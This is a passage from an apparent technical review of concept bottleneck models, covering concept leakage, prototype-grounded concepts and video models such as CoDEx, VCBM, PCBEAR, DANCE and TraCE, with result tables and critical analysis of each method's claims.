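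It is also unclear why the method works. The penalty is meant to reduce how much information the concepts carry about the image, but in some cases the concepts in ordinary models carried less than those in penalised models. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest. Their tests of different penalty strengths were inconclusive, so the lower leakage is better established than their explanation for it.

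### Concepts tied to pictures

Removing extra information from a unit still doesn't show a user what the unit responds to. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, make this visible by attaching pictures to the concepts. Their model works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair in a portrait.
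2. A second network compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, which are small example pictures.
3. Each part takes on the concepts of the prototypes it resembles, such as "blond hair" and "wavy hair".
4. The read-out predicts the answer from these concepts, rounded to 0 or 1.

A user can check in the table of prototypes whether the pictures match their concepts. If two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means that some part of the image looks like one of those two pictures. The model recomputes each prototype's internal vector from its picture to keep the prototype from storing anything the picture doesn't show. Halfway through training, it also replaces each picture with the most similar part of a real training image.

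The table makes some errors easy to fix. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, and it learned wrong prototypes, such as a picture of a 1 labelled with the concept "5". Correcting the concepts of such prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting the prototypes raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%.

The method was only slightly less accurate. On celebrity faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary bottleneck model, and its task accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.0%. On the birds, the two models were about equally accurate. But the method treated each bird photograph as a single part, so a prototype shows an entire bird and can't establish that "striped wing" refers to the wing. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives the user a longer table to read. The user also has to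 trust the network that decides which prototype a part resembles, since its measure of similarity may differ from a person's.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the bird attributes, an independently trained model with little leakage identified the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 unnamed units beside the same 22 concepts reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate, with an average ROC-AUC of 93.7% compared with 93.9% for the first model.

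Leakage is benign, in this account, if it meets two conditions. First, the extra part of the concept layer, R, has to supply what the true concepts leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Second, the information about each concept that matters for the answer must be in the part that a correction replaces. A user can then correct a concept without destroying the extra information, and the correction has its full effect.

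To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga uses the additional task loss described earlier, which replaces every predicted concept with its true value. This loss promotes the second condition only indirectly. The argument is that a network tends to learn the simplest solution, and reading a concept from the place where its true value appears is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. The experiments partly support this, since several leaky models that had barely responded to corrections became responsive when trained with this loss.

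The read-out also appeared to use the named concepts sensibly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the leaky model with those in the independent one. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

This comparison leaves out most of the 500 unnamed units. Their weights may be small, but small contributions can add up to more than the largest ones, as they did in LaBo. The gain of 26 percentage points must come from information that the 22 concepts lack. So for many birds, the named concepts alone would not have given the right answer, and a list of the largest weights does not show this.

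Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage can explain no more with the same incomplete list of concepts and is much less accurate. This reply understates the value of the model without leakage. Its answer depends only on its 22 concepts, so a user who has checked them knows everything the answer is based on, even when the answer is wrong. The leaky model can give different answers for two birds with identical concepts, for reasons the user can't see.

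Those reasons may also be bad ones, such as the background of the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this a legitimate worry but sets it aside as a problem of deep networks in general. The problem is general, but one of the main reasons to use a concept layer is to be able to spot such shortcuts.

How much this matters depends on where the extra information is. If it is in separate units, a linear read-out lets a user compare their total contribution with those of the named concepts and see when the unnamed part determined the answer. The user can't do this when the information is in the decimals of "is female", because its contribution can't be separated from the concept's. The failed spare unit in the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows that adding a separate unit doesn't ensure that the extra information goes there.

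Mahinpei and colleagues also see a use for leakage during development. If soft scores predict the answer much better than rounded ones, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse. An expert can then look for better concepts before anyone relies on the model's explanations.

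## Why is video harder, and how did the first video models cope?

The simplest way to apply a concept bottleneck model to a video is to divide the video into windows, short stretches that each count as one time step, and score every concept in every window. The sequence of one concept's scores is its concept track. But a linear read-out takes one score per concept, so the model must reduce each track to a single number, usually its average or maximum. This step is called pooling.

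Pooling discards the order of events. Suppose a model has the concepts "standing" and "seated" and looks at three windows.

| Action | "Standing" track | "Seated" track | Average of each track | Maximum of each track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting down | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Standing up | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The read-out receives the same numbers for both actions, so it must give the same answer. A deep network or a decision tree would fail just as a linear layer does, and more accurate concept scores wouldn't help, because these are already perfect. A read-out that keeps the windows in order can distinguish the two actions, because the last "seated" score minus the first is 1 for sitting down and −1 for standing up.

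In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) measured how much this matters on real videos. They collected pairs of opposite actions, such as folding and unfolding something, and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features for 16 frames to tell the two actions apart. On 16 such pairs from the Something-Something V2 dataset, the classifier was right 71.6% of the time when the features were kept in frame order and 53.5% when they were averaged, compared with 50% for guessing. The ordered input also contained 16 times as many numbers, which may explain some of the difference. CLIP's concept scores are essentially weighted sums of these unnamed features, so averaging the scores loses the same information.

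Averaging features does less damage when opposite actions aren't exact reversals of each other. On kitchen videos, averaged features reached 63.4%, perhaps because a person who opens a cupboard usually goes on to do something with what is inside.

On some tasks, the order of events hardly matters. Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026), in *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, classified cooking videos into 89 recipes from concepts such as "mince ginger" and "maple syrup". Averaging the concept scores over time gave 86.0% accuracy, and a network that used their order gave 89.5%. They attribute the small gap to the ingredients and utensils, which are often enough to identify the recipe. High accuracy on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow events through time.

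### What else makes video difficult

Many useful concepts describe events that span several frames. *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification* (Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird catching prey. Similarly, a single frame of a bat next to a ball could come just before a hit or just before a miss, and CLIP, which processes one image at a time, cannot reliably distinguish the two. A longer window may contain the whole event, but it may also contain several others.

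Movement is also hard to put into words. A language model can easily list the objects in a kitchen, but describing how a wrist turns when someone unscrews a lid is much harder. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared a label-free concept bottleneck model with verbal motion concepts to a black-box model on the same backbone. The concept model was 2.0 percentage points less accurate on simple body movements, 1.5 points less accurate on general human actions, and 9.0 points less accurate on pairs of opposite actions (77.6% against 86.6%). People rated how well the verbal concepts matched the movement in their highest-scoring clips at 2.2 out of 5 on average. The paper promotes a rival method, but the gap is widest on opposite actions, as one would expect. Its method and a few others replace the words with body poses or the paths of moving points.

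Videos also differ in length, while a linear read-out has a fixed number of weights. Yoshiyama and colleagues used six-second windows that start every three seconds, so a five-minute video has about 99 of them. With 8,973 concepts, that makes almost 890,000 scores, most of them for things that aren't happening. Using all the scores gave only 73.7% accuracy, and the 89.5% came from keeping the 20 highest-scoring objects and 20 highest-scoring actions in each window and setting the rest to zero. *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) pads shorter videos with empty windows, which its model ignores. This makes the inputs the same size but doesn't line up the events, since one person may sit down in the second window and another in the fortieth.

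Labeling takes far more work if someone has to mark when each concept is present. Jeyakumar and colleagues worked with 2,000 baseball clips of 360 frames each and ended up with 78 concepts. Labeling every concept once per clip takes 156,000 labels, whereas labeling every concept in each frame would take 56 million.

Finally, a model can often predict the action from the background. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, tested this with videos in which a person doing one thing appears against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Given the middle frame and 400 possible actions, CLIP predicted the person's action 4.32% of the time and the background's action 15.07% of the time. When the background came from a weather forecast, it predicted "presenting weather forecast" in 89% of cases. In a concept model, a high CLIP score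 for "a person skating" may therefore come from the ice rather than the person.

InternVL3, a model that answers questions about videos, had five answers to choose from. With more frames, it chose the person's action more often and the action suggested by the background less often. A larger version of the model also chose the person's action more often, but it chose the background's action about as often as the smaller version did.

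Models that take this shortcut score well on ordinary benchmarks. When Zhou and colleagues cut the background out of every video, a standard video classifier became much better at the mismatched clips, but its accuracy on 50 ordinary action classes fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Some of that drop comes from losing legitimate evidence, such as the pool in a swimming video. But a concept model can match a black box's accuracy on such data without representing any movement.

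### The datasets

Most results on video concept models come from seven datasets, which differ mainly in how well a model can perform on them without following movement.

| Dataset | What it contains | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| KTH | Six actions by one person, such as jogging and boxing, with plain backgrounds | Telling similar body movements apart |
| Penn Action | 15 actions, mostly from sport, with the body's joints marked in each frame | Following posture |
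| HAA500 | 500 narrowly defined actions | Fine distinctions within one sport or activity |
| UCF101 | 101 actions in online videos | Often little more than recognising objects and places |
| HMDB51 | 51 actions, many in clips from films | Coping with varied scenes and camera angles |
| Breakfast | Ten kinds of breakfast preparation, often lasting minutes | Combining many steps over a long time |
| Something-Something V2 | 174 actions with everyday objects, such as "moving [something] down" | Direction and order, whatever the object is |

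Bagad and Zisserman consider it well established that most video benchmarks other than Something-Something depend largely on static content. Their own results fit this view. A linear classifier on the features of InternVideo2.5, a large video model, reached 88.2% on UCF101 and 71.9% on HMDB51, but only 23.4% on Something-Something V2. Something-Something V2 has more classes, which explains some of the drop but surely not all of it.

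### CoDEx: events in viewers' own words

Jeyakumar and colleagues found their concepts by asking people to explain what they saw. Crowd workers who had passed a test of baseball knowledge watched the 12-second clips, chose one of five labels (strike, ball, foul, out or in play) and wrote down their reasons. A method called CoDEx then turned the explanations into concepts in six steps:

1. Cleaning removes the explanations of broken or unlabelled clips.
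2. Extraction uses a parser, a program that splits sentences into grammatical units, to find short phrases about events, such as "the batter did not swing".
3. Completion searches all the explanations for each phrase. If the parser split "the batter hit the ball into the stands" in the wrong place, this step recovers "the batter hit the ball".
4. Grouping merges phrases that mean the same, such as "the batter did not swing" and "the hitter didn't swing".
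5. Pruning keeps the phrases that reveal most about the label.
6. Vectorisation gives each clip a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every remaining phrase in its explanation.

Grouping needs more than a comparison of the wording, because "the ball passed inside the strike zone" and "the ball passed outside the strike zone" are almost identical as text. CoDEx therefore uses the distance

d = d_text + λ d_label

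where d_text compares the meanings of two phrases as a language model encodes them, and d_label is larger when the phrases tend to occur with different labels. Since one phrase goes with strikes and the other with balls, they stay apart. Pruning then adds phrases one at a time, always choosing the one that most raises the mutual information with the label, until the set has 90% of the information in the full list. The baseball explanations gave 1,885 phrases, which grouping reduced to 225 and pruning to 78.

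To predict these phrases, an image network first turns each frame into 2,048 features, and further layers combine the features of neighbouring frames. The concept layer then gives each phrase one score for the whole clip. This avoids the pooling problem because a unit for "the person sits down" can still learn from the order of the frames.

The bottleneck barely reduced accuracy. Over three training runs, the concept model averaged 68.38% and the black box 68.42%, while results varied by more than one point between runs. This version weights each concept by its estimated importance and uses a small neural network as its read-out. With a linear read-out, accuracy fell to 66.94%. Using single words as concepts instead of phrases lowered it to 63.47%, so the phrases contained information that single words did not. When crowd workers chose the best explanation for a clip from four options, 68%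 of their answers favoured the phrases from the full model.

Jeyakumar and colleagues also trained a classifier on the phrases from the written explanations, without any video. It reached 75.68%, and they conclude that the concept model would improve if it predicted the phrases better. That may be true, but the figure is a poor estimate of how much it could improve. The workers wrote their explanations to justify a label, so a phrase such as "it landed in foul territory" nearly states the label. The zeros, which mark events as absent, are also unreliable because a worker may have seen an event and not mentioned it.

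The main limitation is that the model's output doesn't show when anything happened. Jeyakumar and colleagues point out that some phrases imply an order. For example, "the batter hit the ball on the ground" implies a swing, then contact, then a landing. But the order of two separate phrases is lost. "The fielder caught the ball" and "the runner left the base" could both be present whichever happened first, and in baseball their order can decide whether the runner is out. A user who doubts a score also doesn't know which moment of the video to check.

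### Scene sentences for every frame

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the concept scores for each moment. Its model uses video of the road, filmed from a car, to predict the steering angle and the distance to the car ahead. The concepts are 643 sentences about traffic scenes, such as "a pedestrian crossing", some written by GPT-3.5 and others adapted from human descriptions of driving videos. CLIP scores how well each sentence matches each frame.

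The scores then go into a Longformer, a transformer built for long sequences. A transformer updates each time step's vector by adding a weighted mix of other steps' vectors, with weights called attention. To save computation, a Longformer mostly uses nearby steps, here within a span of eight frames. One extra vector collects information from the whole sequence, and a small neural network turns it into the prediction. This model could distinguish sitting down from standing up because the Longformer receives the tracks in order.

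The table gives the average absolute error on two collections of driving videos, Comma2k19 (mainly highway driving) and nuScenes (mainly city driving). GapFormer is an earlier black-box model, and the models in the next three rows feed unnamed image features into the Longformer.

| Model | Comma2k19: steering | Comma2k19: distance | nuScenes: steering | nuScenes: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
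| ResNet features | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| Vision transformer features | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| CLIP features | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| All 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| 100 random concepts from the list | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The concept model's results are mixed, although Echterhoff and colleagues call it competitive. On Comma2k19, the model with the full list of concepts had a smaller distance error than the other Longformer models but by far the largest steering error. GapFormer beat it in all four columns of the results table. The black-box models' errors also vary so much between columns that some of these models probably failed to train properly. The nuScenes experiments used only 250 scenes of 20 seconds each, a tenth of them for testing.

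Oddly, 100 sentences drawn at random did better than all 643 in every column. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the full list has too many near-duplicates and details too small to see. With 48 random sentences, the distance error on nuScenes fell to 0.02. If the unit is metres, as it is for distances elsewhere in the paper, the error in the distance to the car ahead was two centimetres, which is implausibly small for a model that relies on scores for sentences like "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity".

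The accuracy more likely comes from the side channel, which gives the Longformer the car's past speed, steering angle and distance to the car ahead, along with the concepts. The Comma2k19 frames are a quarter of a second apart, and the distance usually changes very little in that time, so the previous value is already a good prediction. No reported comparison leaves out these measurements or uses them alone, so it is unclear how much the concepts contribute.

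The Longformer also makes it hard to tell how any one concept affected the prediction. It mixes the concepts with each other, with the sensor readings and across time, so the prediction can't be split into a contribution from each concept. Attention indicates which frames had influence, but not which concepts. Echterhoff and colleagues propose using changes in attention to decide when to show the driver an explanation. In their three examples, attention dropped when the car moved into a free lane, and rose when a trailer came into view and when the car reached a junction. Three chosen examples are weak support for this idea if both a rise and a drop count as signs of an important event.

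The sentences often fit the scene. Crowd workers judged the top three concepts for 50 short videos from each collection, and by majority vote at least one was correct in 90% of the Comma2k19 videos and 94% of the nuScenes videos. All three were correct in only 19% and 23% of the individual ratings, respectively. The workers judged only whether the sentences described the road, so their ratings don't show whether the prediction depended on them.

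### VCBM: grouping features across frames

*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) predicts what a driver is about to do and why. Its dataset, DAAD-X, has 1,568 clips of 7 to 15 seconds, each leading up to one of seven manoeuvres, such as a left turn or a lane change. Every clip has a view of the road and a recording of where the driver was looking. Annotators chose the reasons for each manoeuvre from 17 fixed explanations, such as "ego-vehicle is nearing the intersection" (the ego vehicle is the car with the camera). They also chose one of 15 descriptions of the driver's gaze. The labels are very uneven. "A left turn coming ahead" occurs 199 times, while the explanation that the car is nearing an intersection with a green light occurs only twice for right turns.

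The model, VCBM, uses the 17 explanations as its concepts. Its backbone divides a clip into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a few frames, and computes a feature vector for each block. VCBM then sorts the blocks into a few groups, ideally so that all the blocks showing the same traffic light end up together. Each group has a centre with its own features, position and time, all of which the model learns. The distance between block i and centre j is

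d_ij = α (1 − cos(z_i, c_j)) + β s_ij / S_max + γ |t_i − t_j| / T_max

Here z_i and c_j are the feature vectors of the block and the centre, s_ij is the distance between their positions in the picture, and t_i and t_j are their times. Dividing by the largest possible values, S_max and T_max, puts space and time on the same scale. The weights α, β and γ set how much appearance, position and time count. Each block then belongs to every group to some degree:

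w_ij = e^(−d_ij) / Σ_m e^(−d_im)

The new vector for group j is the average of all the blocks, weighted by w_ij.

These groups are much less distinct than the traffic-light example suggests. Suppose there are five groups and α, β and γ are each one third. The distance then lies between 0 and 4/3. Even if a block matches one centre perfectly and is as far as possible from the other four, its weight in the matching group is only 1/(1 + 4e^(−4/3)), or 49%, and the rest is split among those four. Unless training makes the features very distinct, each group is a blend of the whole clip with a moderate emphasis on one part.

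The concept layer scores each explanation using all the groups, then averages to give one score per explanation for the clip. A sparse linear layer predicts the manoeuvre from the 17 scores. As in CoDEx, information about order can reach the scores only through the backbone's features, and the model's output doesn't show when the car was nearing the intersection.

Karuppasamy and colleagues tested VCBM with I3D, a convolutional network, and MViTv2, a transformer. The table gives accuracy for manoeuvres and the F1 score for explanations, averaged over all 17 and multiplied by 100.

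| Backbone | Version | Manoeuvre accuracy | Explanation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Black box | 74.8% | |
| I3D | Plain bottleneck | 74.1% | 18.5 |
| I3D | Bottleneck with grouping | 73.2% | 24.1 |
| MViTv2 | Black box | 64.0% | |
| MViTv2 | Plain bottleneck | 63.3% | 24.3 |
| MViTv2 | Bottleneck with grouping | 69.7% | 29.2 |

Grouping improved the explanations with both backbones, but they remained poor. The average F1 gives rare explanations the same weight as common ones, which makes the task look harder than it is for a typical clip. When all labels are counted together, the best F1 is 49.1. The choice of average also affects the paper's conclusion that transformers are more interpretable. With a plain bottleneck, MViTv2 scores higher than I3D in the table, but I3D is slightly ahead, at 43.5 against 42.1, when all labels are counted together.

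The differences in manoeuvre accuracy are harder to interpret because the test set was small. It held a tenth of the clips, about 157, so an accuracy near 73% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With I3D, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by well under that amount. With MViTv2, the bottleneck scored 5.7 points higher than the black box, which may be a real gain, but it still scored below the I3D black box.

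Five groups worked best for the explanations. With I3D, the explanation F1 was 16.7 with one group, 24.1 with five and 16.1 with ten. Karuppasamy and colleagues suggest that extra groups pick up noise. The weight on the concept loss mattered more. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered manoeuvre accuracy from 74.3% to 73.2% but raised the explanation F1 from 10.1 to 24.1. A model can therefore predict manoeuvres slightly better when its concept scores barely match the explanations, which suggests leakage.

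The driver's gaze seems to have helped at least as much as the grouping. Without it, the plain I3D bottleneck had an accuracy of 68.1% and an explanation F1 of 9.4. Adding a circular cut-out of the scene around the point where the driver was looking raised these to 74.1% and 18.5. There is some doubt about the baseline, however, because a different ablation, which removes two parts of the model instead of the gaze, has a baseline with the same F1 scores but different other figures. One of the two rows may contain a copying error. Shuffling the frames hurt the prediction of explanations more than that of manoeuvres, as expected if explanations such as "nearing" depend on time.

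CoDEx applied a concept-based method to video three years before VCBM, although Karuppasamy and colleagues describe VCBM as, to their knowledge, the first such method designed specifically for video. CoDEx already had a concept layer, concepts that describe events lasting many frames, and layers that combine information over time before predicting those concepts. *Concepts in Motion* (2025), another concept bottleneck model for video, came out a month before VCBM and cites CoDEx. VCBM's more specific contribution is to group features by appearance, position and time before scoring the concepts, which raised the explanation F1 by about 6 points with I3D.

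## Can movement itself be a concept?

The video models described so far explain their predictions with phrases, which describe movement poorly. Two models from 2025 instead show a movement as a short sequence of stick-figure poses. Next to the answer "tennis forehand", for example, a user sees a row of small figures swinging one arm. *PCBEAR* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea in April. In November, *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers, added separate concepts for objects and scenes in a model called DANCE.

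### From joints to concepts

Neither model requires anyone to label movements. PCBEAR first runs ViTPose, a network that estimates where a person's joints are, on every frame of the training videos. ViTPose marks 17 points on the body, such as the elbows and ankles, each with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so a frame becomes 34 numbers. PCBEAR then cuts each video's poses into short overlapping sequences, so a 16-frame sequence, for example, is a list of 544 numbers.

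A clustering algorithm called FINCH groups similar sequences. It links each sequence to its nearest neighbour, treats everything linked together as one cluster, and then repeats this on the clusters to get fewer, broader ones. The researchers choose which round's clusters to use. On Penn Action, successive rounds produced 1,621, 328, 63, 17 and 3 clusters.

Each cluster becomes one concept. The concept has no name, so PCBEAR represents it with the cluster's medoid, which is its most central sequence. A medoid is always a movement from a real video, as ViTPose estimated it, whereas averaging the coordinates could produce a posture that no one took. A training video gets the label 1 for every cluster that contains at least one of its sequences and 0 for the rest.

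The remaining steps follow the label-free method for images. The backbone is VideoMAE, a video network that learned by filling in hidden parts of clips, and its weights stay frozen. A linear concept layer learns to predict the cluster labels from the backbone's features, using the cosine-cubed loss. A sparse linear read-out then learns to predict the action from the concept layer's outputs.

The order of poses in a sequence affects which cluster it joins. Suppose a hand rises through heights of 0, 1 and 2 in one sequence and falls through 2, 1 and 0 in another. The poses are the same, but the heights differ frame by frame by 2, 0 and 2, a Euclidean distance of 2.83. Clustering can therefore separate raising a hand from lowering it. It can also separate fast and slow versions of a movement, or front and side views of the same swing, even where a person would see only one movement.

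PCBEAR uses the pose estimator only to make the training labels. For a new video, the concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features, which also contain information about the background. If every handstand in the training videos takes place in a gym, the handstand unit can learn to detect gyms.

### How many movements does PCBEAR need?

The table shows PCBEAR's accuracy with sequences and with single poses, which the researchers tested as a separate kind of concept. The number of concepts is in brackets. KTH-5 is KTH without "jogging", which the researchers removed because it overlaps with walking and running. HAA-49 contains 49 classes they picked by hand from HAA500.

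| Concepts | KTH-5 | Penn Action | HAA-49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black box) | 96.52% | 95.31% | 79.57% |
| Text | 95.96% (30) | 97.49% (80) | 77.59% (300) |
| Single poses, short list | 95.27% (30) | 97.74% (80) | 81.12% (300) |
| Pose sequences, short list | 96.10% (30) | 97.30% (80) | 78.73% (300) |
| Single poses, longer list | 96.94% (3,324) | 97.84% (170) | 82.65% (2,046) |
| Pose sequences, longer list | 96.51% (257) | 97.90% (328) | 83.90% (2,145) |

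Lee and colleagues conclude that PCBEAR consistently outperforms the black box and that sequences work better than single poses. The results on HAA-49 support this only with more than 2,000 concepts. With 300 concepts, sequences were slightly less accurate than the black box and more than two points less accurate than single poses, though about one point more accurate than text. Single poses were also more accurate than sequences on Penn Action when each used 80 concepts.

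The choice of classes may explain part of this. The 49 classes were chosen as actions that depend heavily on temporal context, but 12 of them are yoga positions, such as "tree" and "bridge", and others include a handstand and a plank. One frame is often enough to recognise these.

The 83.90% is also weak evidence that the movements themselves are useful. PCBEAR has more concepts (2,145) than entries in its feature vector (768), which is the same condition that lets random words work as concepts for photographs, and the comparison doesn't hold the number of concepts per class fixed. The lead over the black box is surprising too, because a black box with a linear last layer on the same features could represent the same classifier. The gain probably comes from how the model was trained.

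With so many clusters, a concept may be very narrow. HAA500 has about 591,000 frames in 500 classes. If a new sequence starts at every frame, 49 average classes would supply roughly 58,000 sequences, or 27 per cluster. Neighbouring sequences would then share all but one frame, and some clusters may contain little more than one moment from one person's performance. The researchers consider it a good sign when clusters correspond to the action labels, but a cluster that occurs in only one action is close to being an illustrated label for that action.

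On Penn Action, which has 15 classes, far fewer concepts were enough. Accuracy was 97.9% with either 1,621 or 328 sequences, 96.7% with 63 and 93.5% with 17. Lee and colleagues recommend 63 as the best compromise for this dataset.

### DANCE: movement, objects and scenes

A video of a baseball swing shows a twisting torso, a helmet and a baseball field, and a classifier could recognise the action from any of them. A heat map over the batter can't show whether the model used the twist or the helmet. DANCE uses separate concept layers for movements, objects and scenes, so a user can see how much each group contributed to the prediction.

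DANCE obtains its movements much as PCBEAR does, but only from short clips around key frames, which it finds by comparing pixel values. It discards sequences in which the pose estimator had low confidence or the joints jumped between frames. For the other two groups, GPT-4o lists the objects that commonly appear in each action and the places where it usually happens. A dual encoder trained on videos and text then scores each phrase against each training video to provide the labels. The movement layer learns to predict its yes-or-no labels with a cross-entropy loss, and a single sparse read-out combines all three groups.

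In one example from Lee and colleagues, DANCE mistook a cricket shot for a table tennis shot, mainly because of the scene concept "table tennis club". When the researchers switched that concept off, the movement concepts led to the right answer. The researchers knew the right answer beforehand, but an explanation that did not separate movement from scene would have made it harder to see which concept to switch off.

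The table compares DANCE with models on the same backbone. HAA-100 has 100 of the HAA500 classes.

| Model | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 89.7% | 97.8% | 73.5% | 88.4% |
| DANCE | 91.1% | 98.1% | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Same objects and scenes, movements in words | 89.9% | 97.7% | 65.3% | 83.7% |
| One undivided list of phrases | 87.4% | 96.3% | 66.5% | 85.5% |

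The third row is the most useful comparison because it differs from DANCE only in the movement concepts. Replacing GPT-4o's descriptions of movement with poses raised accuracy by 0.4 points on Penn Action and 5.4 points on HAA-100. Splitting the phrases into groups did not reliably raise accuracy by itself, since the undivided list did better on HAA-100 and UCF101. The main reason to split them is therefore to make explanations easier to read.

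DANCE's small lead over the black box on KTH may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues trained DANCE and a black box five times each for the paper on TraCE, whose results on verbal motion concepts appeared earlier. Three of DANCE's five researchers also worked on TraCE. On KTH, DANCE averaged 91.3% and the black box 91.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On UCF101, DANCE was 0.8 points behind, much as in the original DANCE paper.

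### Editing weights when the background changes

Separate movement concepts are most useful when the usual background is missing. Lee and colleagues tested DANCE on UCF-101-SCUBA, a version of UCF101 with altered backgrounds in the test videos. In videos of volleyball spiking, a suitable movement concept was active but had no effect because its weight for that class was zero. Setting the weight to 1 corrected 98 predictions and introduced one error, raising overall accuracy from 84.0% to 86.5% without retraining.

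The zero weight is probably a side effect of the sparsity penalty. In ordinary videos, a volleyball court is enough to identify the action, so the penalty discourages the read-out from also giving weight to the spike. The edit worked because the movement unit still responded on the new backgrounds, which is evidence that it did not depend only on the court.

The researchers also edited the weights for golf and tennis swings and report a total gain of 4.3 points, from 77.7% to 82.0%. Accuracy before the volleyball edit was 84.0%, so the two results can't come from a series of edits tested on the same videos. The researchers appear to have chosen the edits by examining errors on the altered videos, so the gain on other videos may be smaller. Someone who doesn't know which actions will fail in a new setting would first have to collect and label some videos from it.

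### Movements without a body

A pose sequence follows the joints of one person. It can't show a ball rolling away, two cups moving towards each other or one person pushing another. DANCE can have "volleyball" as an object concept, but that represents the ball's presence, not its path.

TraCE follows moving points instead of joints. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. Starting from a pixel at position p₀, it adds up these movements:

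p_(r+1) = p_r + F_r(p_r)

Here F_r(p_r) is the estimated movement at position p_r between frame r and the next frame. Over 16 frames, this gives 15 steps, which TraCE stores as 30 numbers. It doesn't store the starting position, so a cup sliding left gives the same path anywhere in the picture. TraCE discards paths that start in the background and keeps the 5% of the rest that cover the most distance. It then clusters these paths and illustrates each cluster with its medoid, as the pose models do. A video's label for each concept is the share of its paths in that cluster, so if 60 of 200 paths slide left, the label for sliding left is 0.3.

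This one method covers hands, objects and people, but the paths also include the camera's movement. If the camera turns right, a stationary cup appears to slide left.

Lee and colleagues compared TraCE with DANCE on Chiral SSv2, which consists of the 16 pairs of opposite actions that Bagad and Zisserman took from Something-Something V2. Over five runs, TraCE averaged 84.9%, DANCE 81.7% and the black box 86.6%. Many of these videos show only hands and objects, so they suit TraCE much better than a method that looks for bodies. On UCF101, TraCE and DANCE both averaged 89.0%. TraCE needs a fairly long explanation to reach its full accuracy on the opposite actions. One TraCE model's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 67.7% when it was limited to an average of five concepts per class.

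The researchers chose paths of 16 frames because they conveyed movements better as concepts, even though longer and shorter paths were more accurate. On Chiral SSv2, 16-frame paths gave 84.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for 32 frames and 86.9% for eight. The 32-frame paths often captured a whole action, which made them less like reusable parts and more like class labels. The researchers found the eight-frame paths too fragmentary to convey a movement.

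One of their experiments also casts doubt on the separation between movement and everything else. TraCE keeps DANCE's three groups of concepts. When the researchers removed all the movement concepts, the model still identified 74.6% of the actions in Chiral SSv2 using only object and scene concepts. Objects and places should reveal little about whether something moves left or right, so a model that used only them could mostly identify the pair of opposite actions and then guess between the two, with an accuracy of around 50%.

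The object and scene scores must therefore carry information about movement. Their units are weighted sums of the same backbone features as the movement units, and their training does not remove movement from those features. The researchers present the drop from 84.2% to 74.6% as confirmation that movement concepts are the most informative group, but the result also means that a contribution from "bottle" may partly reflect the direction the bottle moved. DANCE has the same structure, so it may have the same problem.

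Pictures without names are also harder to use when a question comes in words. To answer multiple-choice questions about videos, TraCE trains a second layer that takes the question and a possible answer and predicts which concepts the video should contain. Movements have no names to compare with the text, so for them this layer learns from correct answers in the training data. On STAR, a set of questions about everyday videos, TraCE was right 55.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for a black box. A similar model with verbal movement concepts did slightly better, at 56.5%.

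Other researchers have returned to words but made them more specific. *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026) takes joint positions as input and uses GPT-3 to describe what each of six body parts does in an action. For a jump, the legs bend at the knees and then push off, while the arms extend overhead. From these descriptions, the system builds a list of concepts for positions, movements and interactions, and it combines the concepts with layers that imitate logical rules. A rule can require two movements together for an action, which a weighted sum of graded scores can't do reliably. Users get phrases again, but the method still covers only bodies.

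### Can people recognise the movements?

Lee and colleagues asked people to rate how well a DANCE concept matched the movement in the six clips where it was most active. DANCE's concepts averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o's phrases and 3.4 for attributes that experts wrote for UCF101. In a separate comparison of whole explanations, more than 70% of responses favoured DANCE over each of three alternatives.

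The later TraCE study gave a very different result for the same kind of concept. Fifty people rated each concept against its four highest-scoring clips. As a control, they also rated the same clips paired with a random concept from the same method.

| Movement concepts | Matching concept | Random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Paths of points (TraCE) | 4.22 | 2.67 |
| Pose sequences (DANCE) | 2.52 | 2.55 |
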